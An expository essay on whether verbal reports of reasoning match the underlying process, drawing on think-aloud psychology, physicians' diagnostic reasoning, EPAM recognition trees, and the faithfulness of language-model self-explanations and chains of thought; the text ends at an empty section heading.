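# Whether verbal reports of how an answer was reached match the process that produced it

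## What is being asked, and what would make a report correct

A verbal report is a statement by a person or a computer program, made during or after a task, about how the answer was reached. The report can be wrong even when the answer is right. For example, a physician may name the correct disease but misdescribe how she identified it. Psychologists have argued since at least the 1920s over how far verbal reports can count as evidence, and the debate has since spread to medicine and the study of language models, the programs behind chat assistants.

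Suppose a man tells his doctor that the right side of his chest has hurt for a week and that painful spots have appeared there in the last few days. She says it is shingles before he has finished speaking, and a student who is sitting in asks her how she knew. *The decision-making processes of UK general practice nurse prescribers* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a nurse thinking aloud about a staged case with these complaints immediately gave the same answer.

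A doctor whose student asks how she diagnosed shingles may repeat the conclusion and say that anyone could see it. Or she may explain that shingles causes pain and then a blistering rash in a band on one side of the body, which is true, but she knew it long before this patient came in. Or she may describe her thinking over the last half-minute, when she noticed that the spots kept to one side, thought of shingles, and was convinced by the week of pain. The student wanted this last account, but a textbook explanation is easily mistaken for it because it mentions the same symptoms and is medically correct.

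The account of the half-minute is about the process, meaning the sequence of internal steps that led from the input to the answer. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) similarly describes a cognitive process as a series of internal states, each transformed into the next. A cue is a piece of input information that can influence the answer, such as the pain or the position of the spots. The textbook recital comes from a stored description, which is what memory holds about a conclusion, whether or not it played any part in reaching that conclusion. It often does play a part, which is one reason the stored description and the process are hard to distinguish. *Transforming clinical reasoning* (Greengrass, 2026) describes long-term memory as holding frameworks ("schemata") through which clinicians interpret new findings. A clinician can both use such a framework on a patient and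 recite it to a student.

A trace is a record made by, or read from, the steps as they ran. A simple example is a file to which a program adds a line each time it applies a rule. Ericsson and Simon also use the term for what a person says while thinking aloud. Her words are a direct trace of what they call heeded information, which is the information she is attending to and so holds in short-term memory, but only an indirect trace of the steps that produced it. The wording of a sentence does not show whether it is a trace or a stored description. For example, "One-sided rash, pain beforehand" could be either. Someone who had never met the patient could recite it as a stored description of shingles, but it could be a trace only if the episode had taken place.

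Sometimes experts cannot say how they reached a decision. A physician quoted in *Decision-making during obstetric emergencies* remarked that after long enough in the work "sometimes you can't really say" why you did one thing and not another. Such steps are called not reportable, because the physician did not hold them in a form that could be put into words when asked. Simon (1992), in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?*, considered this normal in expert intuition, where a person is aware of having recognised something but not of how. A doctor in that position can still answer the student by giving the stored description. If she sincerely offers it as her reason when it was not, she has confabulated, meaning she has invented an account of her reasons without intending to deceive.

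### Four tests of a report

The correctness of a report can be judged on at least four criteria: accuracy, grounding, internality and completeness. A report can do well on one and badly on another. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses the first three as conditions for crediting a language model with awareness of its own internal state, and they apply to people with little change. Completeness is an older criterion, which Ericsson and Simon treat separately from whether reports agree with other evidence.

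A report is accurate if it is true of the process, and complete if it leaves out nothing important. An accurate report can still be incomplete. *Diagnosing intuition* (2025) discusses a family doctor who took a call from a mother whose three-year-old had diarrhoea and was behaving strangely. He broke off his morning surgery, went straight to the house and correctly diagnosed meningococcal meningitis. An account that lists only the two symptoms would be accurate. But the doctor also mentioned that he knew the family well, and *Diagnosing intuition* suggests that he may have heard a change in the mother's voice, or known that she would not ring unless the matter was urgent. If so, the account would be incomplete because it omits the decisive cue.

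Which details are important depends on the level at which the listener wants the process described. Simon points out that explanations in terms of symbols and neurons can both be right, and that psychologists can give the first before anyone has worked out the second. When a doctor tells a student how she reached an answer, she can leave out what her visual cortex did, and the report will still be complete for the student's purposes.

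To be grounded, in Lindsey's definition, a report must causally depend on what it describes, so that if the internal state had been different, the description would have changed accordingly. His example of an accurate but ungrounded report is a language model describing itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the design on which most such models run). The statement is true, but the model may produce it only because its training included statements like it, without inspecting its own design. The doctor's textbook recital is also ungrounded if she would have given it word for word after reading the diagnosis off the patient's chart.

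People readily give ungrounded answers too, and whether they do depends a lot on how the question is asked. Ericsson and Simon imagine an experimenter who asks whether a person used subgoals to solve a problem. A "yes" is weak evidence, because the person could say it without consulting any memory of the solution. If the person immediately describes a specific subgoal that is relevant to the problem and fits the other evidence, the answer is much harder to explain unless the person stored that subgoal in memory while working.

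Lindsey's internality criterion requires that an internal state influence the model's description of it without passing through the model's own visible output. A model that rereads its earlier replies, finds them strange and concludes that a user has manipulated it may well be right, but anyone with the transcript could have drawn the same conclusion. Internality therefore bears on privileged access, which is knowledge of one's own process that an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence would lack. A report that fails this test adds nothing to what the observer already had, but it may still be true, useful and even grounded, since the state caused the behaviour and the behaviour caused the report.

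Suppose the doctor actually reached the diagnosis from the one-sided spots and took the pain as confirmation. We can then judge her possible reports as follows.

| What she says, and where it comes from | Accurate | Complete | Grounded | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The spots kept to one side, shingles came to mind, and the week of pain settled it" (remembered) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "The spots kept to one side" (remembered) | yes | no, the pain is missing | yes | yes |
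| "It was a one-sided rash with pain before it" (recited from the textbook) | yes | nearly | no | does not arise |
| "I reached for the antiviral at once, so I must have thought of shingles straight away" (inferred from her own action) | yes | no | yes, by way of the action | no |
| "I went through the causes of a rash and ruled out the others" (invented) | no | no | no | does not arise |

The student can judge the answers only by their words. By that standard, the textbook recital is about as good as the full recollection, and the invented answer may well impress him most.

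### Faithful and plausible explanations

AI researchers call a report faithful if it correctly states what drove the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to humans. The vocabulary is not settled. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) uses "faithfulness" for accuracy alone, adds "grounding" for the causal link, and reserves "introspection" for reports that have both. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) extends the contrast between faithful and plausible from accounts of reasoning to statements such as "I'm uncertain", which describe a state rather than a series of steps.

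An explanation's plausibility depends on its audience, but its faithfulness does not. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) calls plausibility a user-dependent property that researchers can measure by asking users. An explanation can also be correct about the subject matter and still be unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes this point about models that reach the right conclusion through different reasoning from that given in the explanation. People can do the same when they recite a textbook method after solving a problem another way.

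Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. They argue that anyone who needs the explanation does not already understand the model, and so can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. This is slightly overstated, since a reader can catch an explanation that cites a symptom the program never received. But the argument holds for the harder case, where the program received everything the explanation cites and the question is whether that information affected the answer.

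They also use an invented example to warn against taking usefulness as a sign of faithfulness. A system highlights words in a text as the supposed basis of its answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

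How, then, could anyone test for faithfulness? *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and so rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the proxies can contradict one another. Two of the measures they analyse apply to an explanation that picks out certain inputs as the ones that mattered:

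- sufficiency = (score with all inputs) − (score with only the picked inputs), where lower is better
- comprehensiveness = (score with all inputs) − (score with the picked inputs deleted), where higher is better

The score is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Imagine a diagnostic program that gives shingles a probability of 0.9 when it has both rash and pain, and also 0.9 when it has either one alone. An explanation that picks out only the rash gets a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which is excellent. Its comprehensiveness is also 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, the same as if it had picked out an irrelevant detail. The rash was enough for the answer but not necessary, since pain alone would have produced the same probability. The appropriate measure depends on which of these two facts the explanation is supposed to convey, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice must be justified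 by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

Both measures work by changing the input and observing the output, so they provide evidence about cues. The same is true of a cue weight, which is an estimate, drawn from many judgements, of how strongly a cue affects a judgement. None of these can confirm that the doctor thought of the name before she considered the pain. Testing a claim about the order or content of steps requires a trace or some way of intervening in the process while it runs.

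Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be completely faithful. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it leaves something out, and a determined critic will always find an input for which the explanation doesn't match the process. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for its purpose.

### Terms for language models

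A language model is a program that continues a text. It handles text as tokens, which Greengrass describes as words, parts of words or single characters, and it produces its reply one token at a time. To produce each token, the model passes the text through layers, which are stages of calculation that run in a fixed order. One model that Atkinson and colleagues study has 40 layers. At every layer and every position in the text, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers can record activations in full, but working out what the numbers represent is much harder.

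A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. The model generates it token by token like any other text, so although it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, we need evidence that it is one. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on chosen examples. It adjusts the model's internal settings and so changes how the model handles later inputs.

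An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see whether the answer or the report changes with it. For example, a researcher might add the pattern of numbers associated with a concept to an activation, then ask the model about its own state. Interventions test grounding directly because they create the condition in its definition, "if the internal state had been different".

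### Where the match matters

A laboratory test can confirm shingles however the doctor explains her reasoning, but people rely on the explanation when no such check is available or when it would come too late. Shanklin and colleagues describe a clinician who reads a program's explanation to see whether its diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the explanation is unfaithful, she may trust the diagnosis for reasons that had nothing to do with how the program reached it. A developer tracing an error has a similar problem, since a wrong account of the cause leads the developer to fix the wrong thing. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's actual reasoning. A clumsy explanation would at least make the judge cautious, and they argue that a plausible but unfaithful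 one may be the worst possible outcome.

Atkinson and colleagues list cases where a model's report is difficult or impossible to compare with its behaviour: the output is too long or complicated for a person to follow, the behaviour is too rare to observe reliably, or the report is about reasoning that never shows in behaviour.

United States law requires a lender that refuses a consumer loan to send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues read both the regulations and the purpose of the underlying law as requiring that those reasons reflect the actual basis of the decision. Lenders now make some of these decisions with models whose workings they cannot inspect directly, and researchers have proposed explanation software to generate the notices. If a notice cites low income when a different factor lowered the applicant's score, she will try to fix the wrong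 problem and will have no way to contest the real reason.

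## Which steps of human thinking leave something to report

A doctor can tell her student how she reached a diagnosis only if her thinking left something in memory that she can put into words. In 1980 Ericsson and Simon proposed a model of when this happens. They argued that a psychologist who uses people's statements as data needs a theory of how people produce them, just as a physicist who weighs an object needs at least a basic theory of how the balance works.

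### What short-term memory holds

The model has three kinds of memory. Sensory stores briefly hold what the eyes and ears take in. Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four at once. Long-term memory holds a great deal almost permanently, but people need time to store anything new in it and to retrieve what is there. Each item in short-term memory is a "chunk", a familiar pattern that takes up one place however much the person knows about it. For a doctor, "shingles" is a single chunk, and the rest of what she knows about the disease stays in long-term memory until she retrieves it.

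A chunk can enter short-term memory by recognition or by association. In recognition, a familiar sight or sound calls up its match in long-term memory, sometimes within 50 to 100 milliseconds, and only the result enters short-term memory. Association takes at least several hundred milliseconds per step and can leave its intermediate steps in short-term memory. Someone trying to remember a name may spend a minute recalling the party, then the host, then the host's colleague, and could report each of those steps.

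People can report directly only what is in short-term memory when they speak, and new material soon pushes out the old. Some of it reaches long-term memory first, and the person may be able to retrieve it later. Ericsson and Simon estimate that storing each new chunk takes eight to ten seconds. At that rate, the doctor had time to store three or four chunks during her half-minute with the shingles patient.

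An adult who adds 3 and 4 may have the 3, the 4, the plus sign and the 7 in short-term memory, but nothing in between. She retrieved the answer from long-term memory, so if someone asks how she got 7, she has no intermediate step to report.

By contrast, someone multiplying 17 by 45 with the school method first multiplies 45 by 7, carrying a 3, and gets 315. She then multiplies 45 by 1, shifts the result one place to make 450, and adds the 315 to get 765. Her short-term memory holds the carried 3 and the 315 at different moments, and she could report either. She could not report how she knew that 7 times 5 is 35, because she recalled it directly. Ericsson and Simon expect short-term memory to register steps that last about a second or two, but not shorter ones.

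Partial results also make a report informative. One person might work out 17 × 45 by adding 10 × 45 and 7 × 45, which gives 450 and 315 as partial results. Another might add 17 × 40 and 17 × 5, which gives 680 and 85. Both reach 765, but a listener can tell which of these methods the speaker used from "I got 315" and not from "I multiplied them".

### How practice makes steps unreportable

Steps that a person can report at first may become unreportable with practice. Ericsson and Simon explain this by comparing two ways of running a computer program. In interpretive mode, the computer reads and carries out one instruction at a time, so intermediate results can be inspected. In compiled mode, it runs a version of the whole program that it has translated beforehand. This is typically about ten times faster, but it is less flexible and the intermediate results are harder to get at. Similarly,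 a well-practised person carries out the middle steps of a task without passing them through short-term memory, which psychologists call automation.

In an experiment by Dean and Martin (1966), people learned lists of paired items. Those who had already learned that A goes with B, and B with C, could use B as an intermediate step when learning that A goes with C. Most of them reported using at least one such step, but a group that practised the final list for ten extra trials reported fewer.

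Experts are therefore worse than beginners at reporting how they do some parts of their work, because those parts have become automatic. A medical student who has to check each finding against a list can report the findings he checked. His teacher may reach the same diagnosis sooner but be able to report less about how he reached it.

### Saying, translating and explaining

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization by how much extra work the speaker has to do. At Level 1 she says aloud what is already in words, such as the digits of a sum. At Level 2 she has to find words for something she is attending to in another form, such as a mental image. At Level 3 she has to select, infer or invent what she reports. For example, drivers who must call out every traffic hazard have to judge whether each thing they see is a hazard. Requests for reasons usually belong at Level 3 too,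 because people do many things without attending to a reason.

The levels matter because the extra work can change the thinking. Ericsson and Simon expected Level 1 to have no effect, Level 2 to slow people down and leave gaps in the report without altering the course of their thinking, and Level 3 to alter it. In a study by Gagné and Smith (1962), people practised the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. Those who had to give a reason for every move found shorter solutions and later did better on a harder version. The researchers were therefore no longer observing how people solve the puzzle when left alone.

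Explaining can affect expert judgement too. Ericsson and Simon describe a study by Baranowski in which clinical psychologists judged two series of cases. On the second series, a researcher asked some of them to explain their judgements. These psychologists took two or three times as long as when working silently, and formulas fitted to their judgements in one series predicted those in the other less well than for colleagues who stayed silent throughout. This suggests that explaining had changed how much weight they gave each cue. A student who asks a doctor for reasons during a consultation may therefore change the diagnosis.

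### When to ask, and what to ask

People give concurrent reports while working on a task and retrospective reports afterwards. If someone reports immediately after a short task, some of what she paid attention to is still in short-term memory and can help her recall the rest. But a few seconds of another demanding task, such as repeatedly subtracting seven from a number, can clear short-term memory.

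Concurrent reports can also include steps that the thinker later overlooks. Durkin (1937) had people think aloud while solving block puzzles. Some felt that the solution had come out of nowhere, but the record of what they had said always showed the steps that led to it.

The wording of the question matters as much as the timing. Suppose a researcher waits until the end of a long session and asks, "How did you do these tasks?" Ericsson and Simon list several ways a person could produce an answer. She may remember a method she used throughout. She may recall a few problems and generalise from them, or solve one again and describe that. Or she may describe from memory how one ought to do such tasks. The researcher can't tell from the answer which of these happened, and the person may not be able to tell either.

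The question "What were you thinking just then?" calls for a memory of one occasion. Researchers in applied psychology had long preferred such questions. One team asked pilots returning from combat to recall a particular occasion when they had felt badly disoriented, and then to say what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on. By contrast, a person can't answer from memory what she would have done if the task had been different, because those events never took place.

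### Does thinking aloud change the thinking?

Even a person who only says what is on her mind has to do two things at once. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested what this does to performance. They gave 24 students four kinds of problem, and each student solved one kind silently, one while thinking aloud, and the other two with a report straight after each answer. The problems were:

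- anagrams of five letters
- mental addition of three three-digit numbers
- Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of figures
- choices between two gambles, such as a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30

The students had to multiply to pick the gamble with the higher expected payoff. The first is worth about $2.21 (0.32 × $6.90) and the second about $2.32 (0.54 × $4.30), so the second is slightly better.

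| Task | Accuracy, aloud compared with silent | Time, aloud compared with silent | Statements per problem, aloud | Statements afterwards, seeing only own answer | Statements afterwards, seeing the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | 20 points higher | 22% longer | 9.7 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| Addition | 14 points lower | 7% longer | 10.1 | 7.6 | 13.3 |
| Anagrams | no reliable change | 44% longer | 13.2 | under 5 | 6.3 |
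| Raven's matrices | no reliable change | 7% longer | 17.7 | 4.6 | 10.3 |

The result for addition fits Ericsson and Simon's 1984 warning that talking may disrupt a task that already fills short-term memory. The result for gambles is harder for them to explain, because people handle the numbers in words and should have been able to say them aloud without any effect on accuracy. Talking seemed more likely to affect accuracy on Raven's matrices, where people have to translate pictures into words, but accuracy there hardly changed. Russo and colleagues tentatively suggest that students evaluating the gambles may have done the tedious multiplication instead of taking a shortcut because they knew someone was listening. If so, their reports could have been perfectly accurate, even though the students would have thought differently in silence.

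Only six students worked on each task aloud, so the individual figures are uncertain. A much larger body of evidence supports Ericsson and Simon. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 comparisons between people who reported their thoughts and people who worked silently, with nearly 3,500 participants in all. Thinking aloud had almost no correlation with performance (−0.03). Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts improved performance on average. All the procedures tended to make people slower.

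An average near zero can hide effects that cancel out. Russo and colleagues found no reliable difference between thinking aloud and working silently across their four tasks combined, because thinking aloud raised accuracy on one task and lowered it on another. Fox and colleagues accounted for whether a task was mainly visual and still found no effect, but tasks and people differ in other ways. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's matrices, a test on which Russo's students had shown no reliable change. Russo and colleagues recommend including a silent group in each new study, which still seems sensible.

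Equal scores also don't show whether people took the same steps. Newell and Simon (1972) compared the written attempts, including dead ends, of seven people who thought aloud while proving theorems in logic with those of 64 who had worked on the same problems silently. Both groups had explored essentially the same possibilities, with about the same frequency.

### What people forget and what they add

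The last two columns of the table come from students who solved each problem silently and reported their thoughts as soon as they had answered. They could see only their own answer while reporting, and they made 25% fewer statements about addition and 74% fewer about Raven's matrices than the students who had thought aloud. On the addition and gamble problems, they lost more of the early steps than the late ones. Their reports of addition contained 82% fewer early inferences but only 30% fewer final ones, even though they had typically spent only about 15 seconds on each sum.

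When students saw the problem again, they made more statements, but they may not have remembered more. For addition, the average rose to 13.3 statements, above the 10.1 that students produced while thinking aloud. (The article's text calls this a decrease, but its counts show an increase.) Russo and colleagues suspect that students solved the problem again and reported the new steps. Anyone who can see the three numbers can say "four and seven is eleven, carry the one", whether or not they remember thinking it.

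Some of the surplus may still be genuine, because the students who spoke while adding may have been too busy to mention every step. Russo and colleagues had no perfect record of the mental steps to check either kind of report against. But their comparison suggests caution about a common practice in teaching hospitals, where a doctor explains a diagnosis with the patient's chart open. She may use the chart to work the case out again rather than to remember what she thought.

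### Physicians thinking aloud

In *The Role of Physicians’ First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers*, Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues studied 90 British family physicians who saw simulated patients online while a researcher listened by telephone. Three of the patients had symptoms that could be explained by cancer or by something more common. One, for example, had been constipated for a month and already had irritable bowel syndrome. The physicians could ask for more information before giving a diagnosis, and any patient they did not refer to a specialist came back later with further symptoms.

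Each physician worked silently on one of these three patients and thought aloud about the other two. Consultations averaged 8.33 minutes with thinking aloud and 7.02 without, and the researchers found no effect on diagnoses or referrals. But the silent patient always came first, so practice with the task could have masked a small effect.

When the physicians mentioned cancer after reading the opening description and before asking any questions, they included it in their diagnosis in 67 of 108 consultations (62%), compared with 26 of 104 (25%) when they mentioned only other possibilities. Those who mentioned cancer also asked more questions that could reveal it, and these questions accounted for 29% of the link between first impression and diagnosis. This match between the physicians' early remarks and what they did next is good evidence that the remarks reflected their thinking.

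In another 85 consultations, the physicians began by discussing the questions and tests they wanted without saying what disease they had in mind. They ended up including cancer in 60% of these, almost as often as colleagues who had named it at the start. Many of them had probably thought of cancer early but not mentioned it, so a researcher who took their silence to mean they had not considered it would often have been wrong. Duncker, a psychologist who studied problem solving, warned in 1945 that such a record is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

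### Is "heeded" only another word for "reported"?

Ericsson and Simon treat "heeded" and "stored in short-term memory" as more or less the same thing, which opens their rule that people can report what they heeded to the objection that it is circular. If the only sign that someone heeded a cue is that she reported it, any failure to report a cue could be put down to inattention, and no evidence could count against the rule.

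In an experiment by Rees and Israel (1935), people solved a long series of anagrams whose letters were always scrambled in the same order. When an anagram had more than one solution, they picked the one that fitted the pattern, yet they did not report noticing any pattern. Ericsson and Simon suggest that people solved the anagrams automatically, so the pattern never entered short-term memory. That may be right, and people did notice the pattern when the scrambling was more complicated, which supports it. But Ericsson and Simon are explaining the result after the fact, which is risky. They defend their view in a similar way against Nisbett and Wilson's well-known review of cases in which people misidentified what had influenced them, though they concede that those studies contain little data on what people had attended to.

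To answer the general worry, researchers can predict what people will attend to without relying on their reports. Anyone who uses the school method for 17 × 45 has to keep 315 in mind, whether or not she mentions it. Extra practice should reduce what people can report, and in Dean and Martin's experiment it did. Researchers can also compare reports with behaviour. Dulany and O'Connell (1963) examined 34,408 trials in which people stated a rule and then sorted a card, and in all but 11 they put the card where they had said they would. The agreement is impressive, but people who have just stated a rule have an obvious motive to follow it.

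Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, ran a test that leaves less room for that kind of consistency. Fifty family physicians thought aloud while judging between two diagnoses, such as heart failure and chronic lung disease. The opening information favoured one diagnosis, and the physicians then rated each of a set of further cues chosen to support both equally. Other physicians had already rated the same cues under conditions that kept them from forming a favourite, so Nurek and Kostopoulou could calculate how far each new rating leaned towards the favoured diagnosis.

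In the group that rated each diagnosis separately, physicians said that a cue supported their favourite diagnosis in 78% of cases where their rating was biased towards it, and in 50% of cases where it was not. The person who classified the remarks did not know how biased each rating was, so the remarks gave information about the physicians' thinking that an independent measure confirmed. The match is limited, because a physician who has just said "that fits heart failure" will probably mark the scale to agree. She also described only her assessment of the cue. The researchers could detect her favourite's influence on that assessment only by comparing her rating with the earlier ones.

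The form of the question also affected what physicians talked about. When they rated each cue on a single scale running from one diagnosis to the other, they said 7% of the time that the cue failed to support the less favoured diagnosis. When they used a separate scale for each diagnosis, they said this 26% of the time. The separate scales may have drawn their attention to a diagnosis they would otherwise have overlooked.

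Ericsson and Simon's reply is therefore good where a task fixes in advance what a person must hold in mind, or where her behaviour can be used to check what she says. It is weakest when she says nothing. Wilson (1974) had people learn to sort items into categories and write down the rules they were using. A week later, they sorted the items again using only those rules. Their new sortings agreed more closely with those of strangers given the same rules than with their own original sortings. The written rules had evidently left out something that guided them the first time. They may have been aware of it and not written it down, since the rules averaged only about eight words, or they may never have attended to it.

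## How recognition produces a diagnosis without reportable steps

A doctor who recognises shingles at a glance has the name in short-term memory, but not how it got there. Her memory must have responded to something about the patient, or she would call every rash shingles. There are two main accounts of this process. In one, memory applies a short series of tests to the patient's features, and each result determines the next test. In the other, memory weighs all the features together. Either process could leave the doctor with no steps to report, but the two accounts differ on what a correct report would contain.

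### A tree of tests

The series of tests comes from EPAM, the Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer, an early computer model of how people memorize things. Simon and Allen Newell had the idea in the 1950s, and Edward Feigenbaum wrote the program for his doctorate. EPAM learned pairs of items so that, given the first, it could respond with the second.

EPAM's memory is a tree called a discrimination net. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's article *EPAM*, each branching point tests a feature of the input, and each end holds an "image", a partial list of the features of whatever belongs there. Early versions allowed only two results per test, but a version from 1964 allowed more. To recognise an item, the program applies the first test, follows the branch for that result to the next test, and continues until it reaches an end, where it retrieves the image and anything stored with it. For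 a learned pair, this includes a fragment of the second item, just large enough for the program to find that item in the tree. The program finds the right size by trial and error.

The tree grows when the program confuses two items. Imagine a program of this kind that learns diseases from lists of numbered findings. It first learns disease A, which has findings 1 to 5. It has no tests yet, so it would sort any patient to A. Then it meets disease B, which has findings 1, 6 and 7. To tell them apart, the program needs one finding on which they differ, and it happens to pick finding 2. Next comes disease C, with findings 1, 2 and 3. Because C includes finding 2, the program sorts it to A, detects a mismatch with the image there, and adds a test for finding 4. The tree now works like this:

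- finding 2 absent: disease B
- finding 2 present, finding 4 absent: disease C
- finding 2 present, finding 4 present: disease A

The program has stored five findings for disease A but tests only two of them. This is typical of EPAM. A 1963 review by Feigenbaum and Simon, quoted in the wiki article *EPAM*, describes the tree as growing only about large enough to tell apart the items the program has encountered. Which tests the tree contains depends partly on chance. Testing finding 5 instead of finding 4 would have separated A from C just as well and left the stored record for A unchanged.

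Once the program has learned a pattern, it can use that pattern as a feature of a larger one. In chess, for example, it can learn the pieces, then a typical arrangement around a castled king, then a whole position. Similarly, the "one-sided rash" that a doctor gives as her reason may itself be the result of earlier sorting that she can't report.

Simon and Kevin Gilmartin used an EPAM tree in a program that simulated chess players reconstructing a position from memory. The tree sorted the group of pieces around each point where the simulated eye came to rest. The program stored a symbol for each familiar group in short-term memory, which held up to seven, and used the tree again to turn the symbols back into pieces on squares. It reconstructed positions with 73% accuracy. Its short-term memory held the symbols for the patterns but not the tests that had identified them. If human memory works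 the same way, Ericsson and Simon's rule implies that a player could report the pattern she saw but not how she recognised it.

### Simon's account of intuition

Simon applied the same idea to expert intuition. He noted that people call it intuition when an expert answers quickly and can't describe in detail how she reached the answer. One of his examples is a cook who tells her friends how long to leave a dish in the oven, then adds that she has no systematic rules and goes by experience. Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in her memory, and that information supplies the answer.

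The everyday meaning of "intuition" already includes being unable to explain the answer, so it is no discovery that experts can't explain their intuitions. Simon's substantive claim is that ordinary recognition is enough to produce expert answers. We recognise a friend without knowing which features we used, and we can't describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to pick it out. He also pointed out that chess masters who play many weaker opponents at once hardly calculate ahead, yet play only a little worse than in a tournament. If he is right, most of a master's skill comes from recognition, and she can't report how it works.

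Simon described doctors' memory in terms of productions rather than an EPAM tree. A production is a rule that carries out an action when its condition holds, such as "if the patient has findings 2 and 4, think of disease A". The symptoms trigger a diagnosis or bring to mind further tests that would settle it. Another production then retrieves the likely course of the disease and its treatments. Simon compared this kind of memory to an encyclopedia with an index. The comparison helps to explain why a doctor may know a great deal about shingles but little about how she recognised it. She can recite the entry, but it need not include the index terms that led her there.

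Simon's *Explaining the Ineffable* (1995), a paper for an artificial intelligence conference, discusses intuition again, along with insight and inspiration. *Unpacking Intuition* (2009), by other authors, states the idea more cautiously, as a conjecture that face recognition and intuition may be instances of the same process.

Daniel Kahneman, known for experiments on faulty intuition, and Gary Klein, known for field studies of skilled professionals, disagree about how far to trust experts, but both support the recognition account. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they accept Simon's definition and add that skilled recognition needs an environment with valid cues and enough opportunity to learn them. It must be possible in principle to specify the cues, even if the expert doesn't know what they are.

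A correct answer does not prove that the expert recognised anything. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease. His predictions came true, but any signs he might have given as his reasons would not have explained why. Kahneman and Klein also argue that a skilled intuition feels no different from an unskilled one, so a doctor can't tell from her confidence whether she has recognised a disease or made a lucky guess.

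Recognition is often followed by deliberate checking, which is easier to report. In the 1980s, Klein and his colleagues studied commanders of firefighting crews and found that the commanders usually thought of only one course of action. The commanders then imagined carrying it out, and modified or replaced it if they saw a problem. A commander can probably describe what he imagined, but not how the plan first came to mind. A doctor may also explain well how she checked whether shingles fit the week of pain without knowing why she thought of shingles, and a listener could easily mistake the check for the origin of the idea.

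Interviewers can sometimes recover cues that an expert can't name at first. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) of nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but they couldn't tell the researchers how. The researchers then asked about specific incidents and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital.

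The nurses named cues that no textbook contained, so they can't have been reciting one. But it is less certain that these cues triggered their original suspicions. A nurse who has cared for many infected babies may have built up her own mental description of how they look, including signs that played no part in her recognising any of them. She may also have noticed some of the cues at the time but lacked the words for them, in which case the interviewer helped her describe something she was already aware of.

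### Reciting the record instead of the path

Suppose a patient has findings 1, 2, 4 and 6. The invented program that can diagnose diseases A, B and C tests for finding 2, then for finding 4. Both are present, so it answers A. When someone asks for its reasons, it can retrieve only what is stored at the end of the branch, so it lists the record for disease A, which is findings 1 to 5.

| Finding | In the record for A, and so recited | Present in the patient | Tested |
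|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | no |
| 6 | no | yes | no |

The five recited findings include everything that led to the diagnosis, but only findings 2 and 4 contributed to it. The program never tested for finding 1, which was present, or for findings 3 and 5, which were absent.

The actual path was "finding 2 present, finding 4 present, therefore A". A programmer would find this path easy to understand and could print it by adding an instruction that records each test as it runs, much as some diagnostic programs log their rules. Without that instruction, the program can't report the path, because it stores the tests only as instructions for sorting patients and keeps no record of which branches it followed.

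A more careful program might compare the record with the patient before answering and leave out findings 3 and 5. It would then cite findings 1, 2 and 4, which are all present in the patient and typical of the disease. But this check removes only the mistakes a listener could have found by examining the patient. Neither the explanation nor the patient's chart would show that finding 1 played no part in the diagnosis.

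A recital can also omit the deciding fact. If a patient has only findings 1 and 6, the program tests for finding 2, which is absent, and answers B. It then lists findings 1, 6 and 7 as its reasons, though it tested none of them. The absence of finding 2 decided the answer, but the record for disease B doesn't mention that finding.

The reasons the program gives depend on which disease it diagnosed, not on which tests it ran to reach that diagnosis. Suppose a patient has all five findings of disease A, and a programmer replaces the test for finding 4 with a test for finding 5. The program would still diagnose disease A and give the same reasons, even though it had reached the diagnosis differently.

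### Weighing all the cues at once

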